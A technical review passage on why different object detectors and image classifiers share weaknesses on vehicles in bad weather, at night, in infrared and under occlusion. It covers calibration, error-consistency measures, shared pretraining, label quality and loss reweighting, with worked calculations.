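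At night, Faster R-CNN found 9 of the 22 trucks and DETR found 8. The intervals for their recall, 23% to 61% and 20% to 57%, include their clear-weather recall of 56% and 49%, so chance alone could explain why both detectors had lower recall on trucks at night.

Why, then, did their truck scores fall by 73% and 90%? Most of the answer is that trucks were rare. The clear test has 2,205 trucks in 3,563 images, or 0.62 per image, and the night test has 0.045 per image. In clear weather, YOLO11m's precision and recall imply about 629 false truck detections, or 0.18 per image. At that rate, the 487 night images would contain 86. If YOLO11m also kept its clear-weather recall, it would find 13 trucks, and its precision would be:

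13 / (13 + 86) = 13%

Its precision in clear weather was 67%, and its actual precision at night was 12.6%. The shortage of trucks could therefore explain nearly the whole fall. The same calculation predicts night precision of 5% for Faster R-CNN and 3% for DETR, and their actual figures were 7% and 6%. The calculation assumes similar confidence thresholds by day and night, which the paper does not state.

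The hardest categories also differ more between detectors when the night results are scored by recall. Buses remain the worst category for all five detectors, but trucks are among the two worst only for the three YOLO models, which are the most alike in design. Faster R-CNN's recall fell by 27% for trucks and 34% for people, and DETR's fell by 25% for trucks and 44% for people.

### Other explanations for the shared order

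The categories' order of difficulty in snow matches their order of rarity in the training images, which contain 2,732 buses, 7,424 trucks, 16,784 people and 139,549 cars. Any network has fewer examples to learn from when a category is rare, so different architectures trained on the same images could have the same order of difficulty. With only four categories, the match could also be luck, since a random order would match one time in 24.

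Rarity in training cannot be the whole explanation. In clear weather, YOLO11m scored almost as well on buses (0.62) as on people (0.64), although it had trained on six times as many people. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, which does not fit the idea that rarity might matter more in unfamiliar weather, when a network has to rely on a wider range of examples. However, the fog images contain only 23 buses, so this counter-example is also weak.

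Another possible cause is the change from American to Swiss roads, which Mahin and colleagues do not discuss. American long-distance trucks often have a long bonnet, while European trucks usually have a flat front, and buses differ as well. Cars and people differ less between the two countries. These differences could make every detector's performance drop most on buses and trucks even if the weather did no harm.

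European designs are unlikely to be the main problem for trucks, because they should have lowered the score in fog too. The fog images are also Swiss and contain 401 trucks, a much better sample. YOLO11m scored 0.659 on those trucks, slightly above its 0.634 on American trucks in clear weather. The fog images contain too few buses to rule out the same explanation for buses.

DETR adds little to the evidence on architecture because it was weak even in clear weather. Its mAP50 of 0.280 was less than half that of YOLO11m. It found just as many cars (76%), but only 40% of its car detections were correct, compared with 85% for YOLO11m. Mahin and colleagues trained all five detectors at the same learning rate, which was ten times the rate DETR's developers used for the transformer. This may have hurt DETR's training.

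Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, did much better in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It scored 63.9% when trained and tested on daytime images, slightly above YOLOv8's 62.5%, but fell to 43.0% at night, a relative drop of about a third. DETR's low clear-weather score in the five-detector study is therefore probably due more to how it was trained than to its use of a transformer.

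### How far to trust the confidence scores

The detectors differed much more in how well their confidence scores matched their accuracy. A well-calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Mahin and colleagues grouped the detected boxes into bins of similar confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all boxes in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

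| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

DETR's error of 0.579 at night means its confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. The YOLO models seem almost perfectly calibrated, and the paper concludes that their confidence is more reliable in bad weather.

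That conclusion may be too generous. The YOLO models' calibration error was lower in every adverse condition than in clear weather, even though their detection scores fell by more than half at night. This may be because, in standard tests, YOLO software keeps many boxes with near-zero confidence. Nearly all of these boxes are wrong, as their low confidence predicts, and they can outweigh the boxes that matter in the calibration error.

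Suppose a detector outputs 950 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 50 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 60% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, about the same as the YOLO models'. Yet its confidence is 30 points too high on the boxes that a driving system would act on. The paper does not state which boxes it included, so its calibration results cannot show which detector's confident detections are safest to use.

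### Counting the errors that two models share

Category scores show where models fail on average, but not whether they fail on the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure for this called error consistency, written κ. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

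Take two models that each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and suppose that both are wrong on 60.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 860 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 |

The observed agreement is (860 + 60) / 1,000, or 0.92. If the errors were independent, the models would both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82. This gives κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. κ is much lower than the raw agreement because most of that agreement comes from both models usually being right.

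A κ of 1 means the models fail on the same images, and 0 means they share no more errors than chance predicts. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the values in between as a rate of copying. When two models are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one model would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. In the example, copying 56% of the responses would produce the 60 shared errors.

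This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ. If model B were right on only 700 images, κ could not exceed 0.41, even if B were wrong on every image that A got wrong. A low κ between a strong and a weak detector, such as YOLO11m and DETR, may therefore reflect their difference in accuracy rather than different kinds of error.

The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test images, allowing repeats, recalculate κ, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example with 1,000 images, it would run from about 0.47 to 0.64. With 400 images, they found intervals about 0.2 wide, and wider ones for models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They conclude that many published differences in κ between vision models are too small to distinguish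 from chance.

Comparing detectors takes an extra step because one image can contain many vehicles. *Differences in Detection* (2026) matches the boxes of two detectors to the same labelled objects and sorts the objects into those found by both, by only one and by neither. These counts are enough to calculate κ for missed objects, but false alarms need a separate count because they match no labelled object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure for a whole set of detectors, using the share of incorrect outputs common to all of them.

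### Images that defeat every network

Research on general image recognition has found much more overlap than chance would produce. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) began with a standard ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the order of the training images or the random starting values. They tested the networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Almost regardless of what they changed, κ was around 0.7. Switching to DenseNet-121, another convolutional architecture, mattered no more than changing minor settings.

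All 13 networks labelled the same 48.2% of the photographs correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. On average, each network mislabelled about 31% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent and every photograph equally hard, all 13 would be expected to fail together on less than one photograph in the whole set, but they did so on about 7,150.

Meding and colleagues then compared 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a CLIP model and a heavily compressed convolutional network. They called the 46.0% of images that at least ten networks got right "trivial" and the 11.5% that at least ten got wrong "impossible". Incorrect labels explained only a small part of this split. Nine people who saw pairs of images, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, picked the harder image 81% of the time. Images with several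 kinds of object or an unusual presentation were more often impossible.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ between different networks often fell to nearly zero. They conclude that these images hide real differences between the networks. But part of the fall is automatic, because removing images on which nearly all the networks agree also removes agreement. With two networks, only disagreements would remain. The effect is weaker with a dozen networks, but it still lowers κ.

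*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared vision models with people on heavily distorted photographs and found values of κ no higher than about 0.45. Differences in accuracy limit some of these values, but the contrast with the 0.7 between networks suggests that networks' errors resemble one another's more than they resemble people's.

ImageNet mixes very different objects, whereas telling one car model from another depends on small details. In *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) tested five methods specialised for this kind of fine-grained classification. On a cleaned-up set of 5,661 bird photographs, each method classified about 90% correctly, but all five failed on the same 192 images (3.4%). If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no image that all five got wrong.

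Five different methods had fewer errors in common than five copies of one method, so the design still affected which photographs were misclassified. When Anderson and colleagues trained five copies of a single method, all five copies failed on the same 4% to 7% of the photographs, depending on the method. However, the test covers a narrow range of designs, because four of the five methods use ResNet-50 to extract features from the image.

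The researchers also found images in Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, that all five methods misclassified, but they analysed the causes only for birds. Those causes included near-identical species, poses missing from the training images, and poor image quality such as occlusion or bad lighting. The image-quality problems resemble the conditions that affect vehicle images, but the bird results don't show how common such images are on the road.

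### Families of vision-language models

Newer models trained on much larger collections still share many errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and Molmo, on three sets of questions about photographs, and calculated the correlation between each pair of models' scores on individual questions. For two equally accurate models whose answers are scored only as right or wrong, this correlation equals κ.

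| Benchmark | Questions | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (everyday scenes) | 20,001 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 12,578 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 |

The last column estimates how many fully independent models would carry as much information as the 17 real ones. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which show how much of the variation lies along each separate pattern of errors:

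effective number = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₇)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₇²)

The result would be 17 if the models' errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

Bugaud attributes the low numbers to errors shared within families, but his own correlations suggest that these are a small part of the cause. If every pair of models on VQAv2 had only the cross-family correlation of 0.53, the formula would still give about 3.1, instead of 2.9. Most of the overlap is therefore common to all the families. Some of it may come from the scoring, because VQAv2 gives partial credit based on ten people's answers, so an ambiguous question can lower every model's score.

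Combining models also shows how much their errors overlap. On VQAv2, the best single model scored 86.3% and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model had a correct answer but the majority outvoted it. Choosing the best answer that any model gave to each question would have scored 95.1%, so the models do make different errors, but voting does not reliably select the correct answer.

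### The same categories or the same vehicles?

Detectors can find the same share of a category without finding the same vehicles. YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m each found five of the 22 trucks in the night images, a recall of 22.7%. If they all found the same five, κ between any two of them is 1, and running all three together still finds only five trucks. If no two of them found the same truck, κ is about −0.29, and together they find 15. Mahin and colleagues do not report results for individual vehicles, so we cannot tell from their study whether a second detector would find the buses and trucks that the first one missed.

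Two models can have the same score in every category and still fail on different images, although models that fail on exactly the same images must have the same scores. A hard category can also create a positive κ by itself. Suppose two classifiers each label 99% of 500 cars and 60% of 500 buses correctly, and their errors are independent within each category. Across all 1,000 images, κ is 0.23 because both classifiers make most of their errors on buses, but among the buses alone it is zero. Calculating κ separately for each category removes this effect.

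Hard images often cluster in hard categories. Meding and colleagues found that about 60% of ImageNet's bird photographs were trivial and fewer than 5% impossible, compared with 20% and 10% for tools, containers and other objects. One network's accuracy ranged from about 10% to 100% across categories, and freight cars were among its ten easiest.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared the errors of ten networks on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelength. The pixels that all ten networks got wrong belonged almost entirely to two categories, while the errors that only one network made were spread across the scene. In one run, all ten networks got the same 1,779 pixels wrong, and 83% of the wrong labels on those pixels came from mistaking one of the two categories for the other. Images that every network misclassifies may therefore reflect confusion between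 two similar categories, as could happen with buses and trucks.

In *Losing the name before the box* (2026), Bui, Moon and colleagues fine-tuned three detector architectures that had not shared a pretraining run for a narrow task. They then measured how often each still placed a box around objects outside that task. The three architectures agreed on which of 333 categories lost coverage. Agreement across so many categories is stronger evidence than a shared ranking of four. Other tests found less agreement. In *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), the categories most sensitive to prompt wording differed between detector families, and in *FailBench* (2026), 13 models that judged robot tasks mostly failed on different samples.

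For vehicles in snow, the missing comparison would only require recording which of the 68 buses each detector found and calculating κ from the buses alone. With so few buses, a κ of 0.5 would have an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, or wider if the same bus appears in several frames. A useful answer would need several hundred buses from many separate drives.

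## Why do different architectures share these weaknesses?

Different networks could miss the same buses in snow because the pictures show too little of them, because the training images contained few buses, or because of something else the networks have in common. Any of these could produce the same low score, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
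|---|---|
| The image lacks the detail the task needs | People fail on the same image, and training on similar images doesn't help |
| The category or condition is rare in training | More examples raise the score, and balancing the training set removes the gap |
| The networks learned from the same pretraining data | Networks with different pretraining fail on different images |
| The networks rely on the same easy cue | Changing that cue alone changes the networks' answers but not people's |
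| The label is ambiguous or wrong | Annotators disagree, and new labels remove the errors |

Several causes can affect one image. A bus half covered in snow may be both rare in the training set and hard for anyone to see.

### Four networks on seven vehicle datasets

Silva and colleagues varied both the network and the training data in their Unconstrained Vehicle Identification Benchmark (UVIB). The benchmark contains 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian datasets. Fixed traffic cameras took 57,798 of them, and the other 27,037 "general" images come from more varied cameras and viewpoints. Each image has three labels: front or rear, suitable or unsuitable for identifying the make and model, and reliable or unreliable colour.

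The researchers fine-tuned every layer of ImageNet-pretrained versions of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50, ViT/B-16 and YOLO11s-cls, a compact classifier. They did three runs for each combination of network and test design. The table gives F1 on unsuitable images, in per cent.

| Training images | Test images | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | ViT/B-16 | YOLO11s-cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets | Same seven datasets | 84.9 | 84.1 | 81.0 | 61.6 |
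| Four datasets of both kinds | Other three datasets | 68.8 | 58.1 | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| General | Traffic cameras | 56.7 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 33.6 |
| Traffic cameras | General | 47.5 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 21.3 |

All four networks in the last row had lower overall accuracy (93.1% to 96.8%) than the program that always outputs "suitable" (97.6%). In the opposite direction, the same program would score 84.0%, still higher than ResNet-50 (83.2%) and ViT/B-16 (82.9%).

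Silva and colleagues conclude that the change of images matters more than the choice of network. Their results support this on all three tasks, though much less clearly for unsuitable images. The next table shows the average score for each test design over the four networks, and the difference between the best and worst designs. It also shows the average score for each network over the test designs, and the difference between the best and worst networks.

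| Score | Best minus worst test design | Best minus worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Front or rear, accuracy | 19.2 | 5.3 |
| Reliable colour, accuracy | 27.1 | 2.5 |
| Unsuitable images, F1 | 38.3 | 27.4 |

Part of the 38-point difference is because unsuitable images are rarer in some test sets, which lowers F1 by itself. The networks differed by 40 points on the three unseen datasets, so a team that expects new cameras has good reason to compare networks.

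These figures use each category's F1 because the paper's macro F1 scores don't match them. For EfficientNetV2 on colour, trained on traffic cameras and tested on general images, the two categories' F1 scores are 74.2% and 54.7%, which average 64.5%, but the paper gives a macro F1 of 75.6%. It explains that it averaged macro F1 over the three runs, but that average would also be 64.5%, apart from rounding.

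Recall separates the causes better than F1 does, and the published figures are enough to work it out:

unsuitable images found = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

Here "errors" means misclassified images of either kind. When EfficientNetV2 went from traffic cameras to general images, it made about 865 errors, so it found about 391 (0.475 × 865 / 1.05) of the 641 unsuitable images, a recall of 61%.

| Training images | Unsuitable images in training | EfficientNetV2 recall | ViT/B-16 recall |
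|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets | 5,900 | 82% | 77% |
| Traffic cameras | 5,600 | 61% | 58% |
| Four datasets of both kinds | 1,200 | 58% | 18% |
| General | 400 | 54% | 17% |

Detail missing from the images cannot explain most of these losses. About 94% of the unsuitable images come from traffic cameras, so the results in the first and last rows are for much the same kind of picture. EfficientNetV2 found 82% of the unsuitable images after pooled training but only 54% after training on general images. Many of the images it missed after general training must therefore have contained enough detail to be identified, although near-identical pictures in the pooled training and test sets may inflate the 82% figure.

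Rarity alone doesn't explain the results. The traffic-camera training set has almost as many unsuitable images as the pooled one, yet recall on unfamiliar images was about 20 points lower for both networks. The general images may also be harder, and breaking down the pooled scores by source would show whether they are. Scarcity hurt ViT/B-16 far more than EfficientNetV2. The two networks were within 5 points with more than 5,000 examples, but about 40 points apart with 1,200 or fewer.

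### Labels that no network can match

Silva and colleagues' annotators often disagreed on whether a picture shows a vehicle's colour reliably, with κ of 0.62 and 0.69 on two samples. The two labels are almost equally common, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and these κ values imply that the annotators disagreed on about 16% to 19% of the images. If both made errors independently and equally often, each was right about 89% to 92% of the time.

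With pooled training, the four networks scored between 90.4% and 93.5% on colour, about as well as a single annotator would. Borderline labels may therefore account for many of their remaining errors, which would also explain why such different networks had similar scores. Annotator agreement (κ) isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy, because Silva and colleagues reviewed disputed images in several rounds, and a network can learn the conventions they settled on. Ambiguity also can't explain the fall to between 61.9% and 69.5% on general images after training on traffic-camera images. The paper gives no agreement figure for unsuitable images, where annotators must also use judgement to separate partial from severe occlusion.

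Detection datasets have a different problem, which is that some objects are unlabelled. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had at least 11 people judge the category of every object in four well-known datasets. In KITTI, the number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects were small or occluded, and some lay in regions deliberately ignored in KITTI. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly recognised, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original total.

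If a detector finds a half-hidden car that the original annotators skipped, the benchmark counts the detection as a false alarm, whatever the detector's architecture. Missing labels can therefore make different architectures appear to share a weakness that they don't have. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain confusion between buses and trucks, because only 2.6% of KITTI's labels and 0.1% of those in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, had the wrong category. Penquitt and colleagues also found that better labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same.

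Some labels describe things that the image doesn't show. *AutoVDC* (2025) found KITTI boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden from the camera. *ACDC*'s annotators could use the original video and the paired picture from normal conditions to label regions that are unreadable in the adverse image, but a network given only that image has to predict those labels without the extra information.

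*Ten Architectures, One Error* comes close to isolating missing information as a cause of shared errors, though in aerial images of farmland. Its ten models include a random forest and a support vector machine, which are older methods without neural layers. The one large pretrained model considered for the study was left out. All ten models misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in each of five runs, which the paper attributes to two crops having nearly the same spectrum. Because the models share neither a design nor pretraining, their agreement suggests that the errors come from the data, although all ten learned from the same labelled pixels.

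### Rare categories and difficult ones

Rarity is not the only cause of gaps between categories, because they also appear when the training set is balanced. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, has equal numbers of images in ten categories, but a standard network in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) classified 91.4% of the cars correctly and only 62.5% of the cats. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) also found large differences in recall between categories of equal size.

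Trucks were the second-easiest category in that CIFAR-10 test, at 87.1%. They are therefore not always hard for networks to classify, so their rarity could be a cause of the low truck scores on road images. The comparison is loose because six of the other categories are animals and none is a bus.

*Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of examples in each category with a detector's average precision on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The correlation was −0.17, so more common categories did not tend to score higher. But with only 20 categories, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.29, so having more examples could still have a modest benefit. Categories with more varied examples scored lower, and those whose examples covered a larger total area scored higher. Total area also grows with the number of examples,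 so this result doesn't completely separate the effect of size from that of rarity.

Training can also widen a difference in difficulty. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured this with groups of equal size:

amplification = gap after training on both groups together / gap after training on each group separately

Bell and Sagun merged an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, and trained ResNet-18 on the combined task. The network learned the easy part faster. It eventually labelled every training image in both parts correctly, but on new images the accuracy gap between them stayed wider than expected from training on each task separately.

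Over 30 such combinations, the amplification was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, which would turn a gap of 10 points into about 12. For LeNet, a small early convolutional network, it was 0.84 ± 0.04, so joint training narrowed the gap. Simpler models like LeNet were also less accurate overall and may have done poorly on both groups. The amplification seen in ResNet-18 can widen an existing gap between cars and buses but is too weak to create a large one on its own.

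Bell and Sagun also ranked pairs of categories by how hard they were for each model to tell apart. The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models, but some of the correlations were weak. The distance between the average images of two categories explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. So some categories are harder for most models, but one model's hardest pairs do not reliably predict another's.

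### Cues that make the task easy

Networks can score well by learning something that merely accompanies the right answer, and UVIB allows this in several ways. For example, one dataset among the general images has only front views and another only rear views, so a network could learn to recognise the dataset instead of the side of the vehicle. After training on general images, the networks identified the side correctly in 73.1% to 83.7% of traffic-camera images, while always answering "rear" would have scored 75.9%. This shortcut can be only part of the cause of the weak results, because about three-quarters of the general images come from a dataset with nearly equal numbers of both views.

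Different architectures learn the same shortcuts. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks from different families, including a modern convolutional network and a transformer, to tell which dataset a picture came from. Most errors occurred where the datasets overlapped in image resolution, which suggests that the networks relied heavily on resolution instead of what the pictures showed. The paper notes that this doesn't prove resolution was the only cue.

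Texture is the best-known candidate for a shared cue. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks usually named the texture, while people named the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that this test shows which cue a network uses when the two conflict, not how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures. They removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured what share of its original accuracy each network kept.

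| | Local shape scrambled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's transformer | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Every network's score fell most when the picture was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which scrambles local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score on this test and brought it within two points of ViT's. Training therefore affected the score far more than the choice between these two designs.

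Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. They describe every picture by a fixed set of simple measurements and compute the damage as:

damage = 1 − (separation of the categories after the change / separation before it)

Jiang and colleagues compared the effects of blurring and warping images on five convolutional networks. When both changes equally reduced the separation between categories, measured as the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, all five networks lost more accuracy from blurring. The researchers conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape. But blurring also weakens edges, which are part of local shape, so the result doesn't fully distinguish the role of texture from that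 of shape.

For vehicle images, the points on which the two studies agree may matter more than their dispute. Both found that networks depend on fine local detail, whether it counts as texture or shape. Noise, falling snow and weak infrared contrast degrade that detail. Both studies also found that networks lose little accuracy without colour. In Jiang and colleagues' test, convolutional networks kept 91% of their accuracy on greyscale pictures and 68% on blurred ones, while transformers kept 96% and 84%.

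### The effect of shared pretraining

Nearly all the vehicle classifiers described so far were pretrained on ImageNet or similar photograph collections. If this pretraining caused their shared errors, changing the pretraining data should make the models' errors differ more than changing the architecture does. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested this with 82 models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They compared each model with a standard ResNet-50 and counted the images that only one of the two labelled correctly. To keep the comparison fair, they mostly used models with ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%.

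Errors differed least between two copies of ResNet-50 with different random starting values, more between architectures, and most between models trained on different datasets. Changing the dataset made models better at particular groups of categories, but changing the architecture did not. A CLIP model was better than ResNet-50 at human-made objects, a group that includes vehicles, and worse at natural ones. This is good evidence that training data help determine which categories are difficult. However, the models with the most distinctive errors usually differed in training method as well as data.

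*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains why a shared pretrained network makes joint failures more likely. Let q be the probability that a model misclassifies a particular image after fine-tuning, which depends on the pretrained network it started from. For k models fine-tuned independently:

chance that all fail, shared pretrained network = average of q^k

chance that all fail, separate pretrained networks = (average of q)^k

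Models that share a pretrained network are at least as likely to all miss the same image as models pretrained separately. Suppose half of all pretrained networks lead to a 90% error rate on a certain bus and half to 10%. Three models with separate pretraining all miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³), while three that share a pretrained network all miss it 36.5% of the time (the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³). Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot remove a blind spot that comes from the shared network.

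Such blind spots don't always persist after fine-tuning. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that a pretrained CLIP model's gaps between men and women, or between people with lighter and darker skin, did not predict the gaps after the model had learned a new task. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that models inherit some dependence on where objects appear in the picture from ImageNet pretraining. But models trained from scratch depended on position slightly more, so pretraining was not the only source.

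Models can also share weaknesses without sharing a pretraining run. Bui and colleagues' three detectors had no pretraining run in common but lost coverage of the same categories. Similar design may add to the overlap. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that models with similar architectures tend to make similar errors. Comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret when pretraining differs too. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a study of cell images, found that pretraining greatly improved both convolutional networks and transformers and narrowed the apparent gap between them.

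### Two ways for an image to be difficult

A network's layers can give some indication of why an image is hard, which error counts don't show. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found the 30 training images whose representations at each layer were most similar to a given image's, and took their most common label as that layer's prediction. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every prediction matches the network's final output. Easy images have a low depth because the early layers already place them among images with the same label.

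Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet-18 on different parts of CIFAR-10, so each image was in the training set for some copies and not for others. Depth measures how hard it is to reach an answer when the image is unseen, and how hard it is to connect the image with others that share its label when it is in the training set. Combining high and low values of these two depths gives four kinds of image, illustrated here with examples from the "bird" category.

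| Depth when unseen | Depth when in training | Kind of image | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like another category | Birds against a blue sky, mistaken for aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous without its label | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous even with its label | Unclear pictures and rare kinds |

A bus behind a car would probably look like another category, because the car's lights and wheels support a confident wrong answer. A distant vehicle in heavy snow is more likely to be ambiguous even with its label. Mislabelled images also tend to look like another category, so a wrong answer with a low depth may be a reason to check the label.

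Prediction depths were similar across architectures, and more similar between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and one without convolutions. For the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their labels, the guess at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the final answer only 25%. The researchers needed the correct labels to find those images, so this result can't be used directly to improve a classifier.

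*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) adds human judgement to the comparison, using labels from 51 people for each CIFAR-10 test image. A network's error is probably unavoidable if people also disagree about the image, but if people find the image easy and the network is confidently wrong, it has probably learned a misleading cue. In one example, a network classified a truck without a cabin as a ship, and this prediction was already fixed in its early layers. People identified the truck easily, so the image must have contained enough information to classify it correctly.

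### Which explanations fit infrared, winter and occlusion?

Classifiers probably make errors on infrared images both because the images lack detail and because they differ from the images the networks were trained on. Fine-tuning closed nearly half of the performance gap between colour and short-wave infrared images, which it could not have done if missing detail were the only cause. Losing colour is unlikely to be the main problem for recognising make or type, since networks do well on greyscale photographs. The remaining errors on make are consistent with badges losing contrast in infrared, though a shortage of infrared training images may also contribute. Pretraining on colour photographs plausibly explains why infrared images are unfamiliar to different networks. Comparing them with networks pretrained on infrared images would test this.

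The strongest evidence that models depend on familiar backgrounds comes from winter images, because Gamerdinger and colleagues' camera detectors found roadside posts on snow-covered roads after training on such scenes. Missing detail better explains the errors in extreme snowfall and on white cars against snow. Performance drops more on buses and trucks, which is consistent with both their rarity in the training data and the change to European vehicle designs.

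Occlusion causes errors in different ways, depending on what is hidden and what hides it. A covered badge removes information, while a car in front of a still recognisable bus adds a misleading cue. For UVIB's unsuitable images, unfamiliar cameras, scarce examples and an unclear boundary between the labels all contribute. The scarcity also affected the architectures differently, so replacing ViT/B-16 with EfficientNetV2 could help a team that has only a few hundred examples of severe occlusion.

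## What narrows the gaps, and what does it cost?

When a condition is rare in the training set, the most direct remedy is to collect more images of it. Pooling the seven Brazilian datasets raised EfficientNetV2's recall on unsuitable images from 54% to 82%. But new images take time to label, and they can make a network worse at categories they rarely show. When Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned RF-DETR on their colour road images, its average precision rose from 45.2 to 56.8 for trucks and from 36.0 to 49.5 for buses, but fell from 39.7 to 35.2 for people and from 43.4 to 29.6 for motorcycles. The new images contained only 87 motorcycles, so fine-tuning probably overwrote part of what the network had learned from a much larger collection of photographs.

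Mehra and colleagues also trained a separate network for each kind of weather, but this did not help. YOLOv8x often did worse than when it trained on all the weather together, probably because each network had too few images. Training one RF-DETR on an equal mix of colour and short-wave infrared images gave a single model for both cameras, but lowered the score on each by 2 to 3 points.

Training on more images of ordinary conditions can raise scores on both clean and degraded images while widening the gap between them. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Reda, El sheimy and Moussa fine-tuned the detector RT-DETR-L on clean images from KITTI. Its score rose from 34.3 to 79.1 on clean images, but only from 32.5 to 51.8 on one set of images with artificial blur, noise and changes in brightness, so the gap grew from about 2 points to about 27.

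### Giving difficult examples more weight

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total loss, a sum of penalties over all the examples, so common categories have the most influence. The simplest correction is to multiply the penalties for rare categories by a larger weight. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) adds a factor that depends on how difficult each example is:

focal loss = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

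Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, α is the weight of the category, and γ sets how sharply the penalty shrinks for easy examples. With α = 1 and γ = 2:

- easy example, p = 0.9: ordinary loss 0.105, focal loss 0.001
- hard example, p = 0.3: ordinary loss 1.204, focal loss 0.590

The hard example counts about 11 times as much as the easy one under the ordinary loss and about 560 times as much under focal loss. Focal loss was designed for detectors that check many positions in each image, nearly all of them empty background. A rare category benefits only if the network tends to give its correct label a low probability. The labels of mislabelled and unreadable images also get low probabilities, so focal loss increases the influence of those images too.

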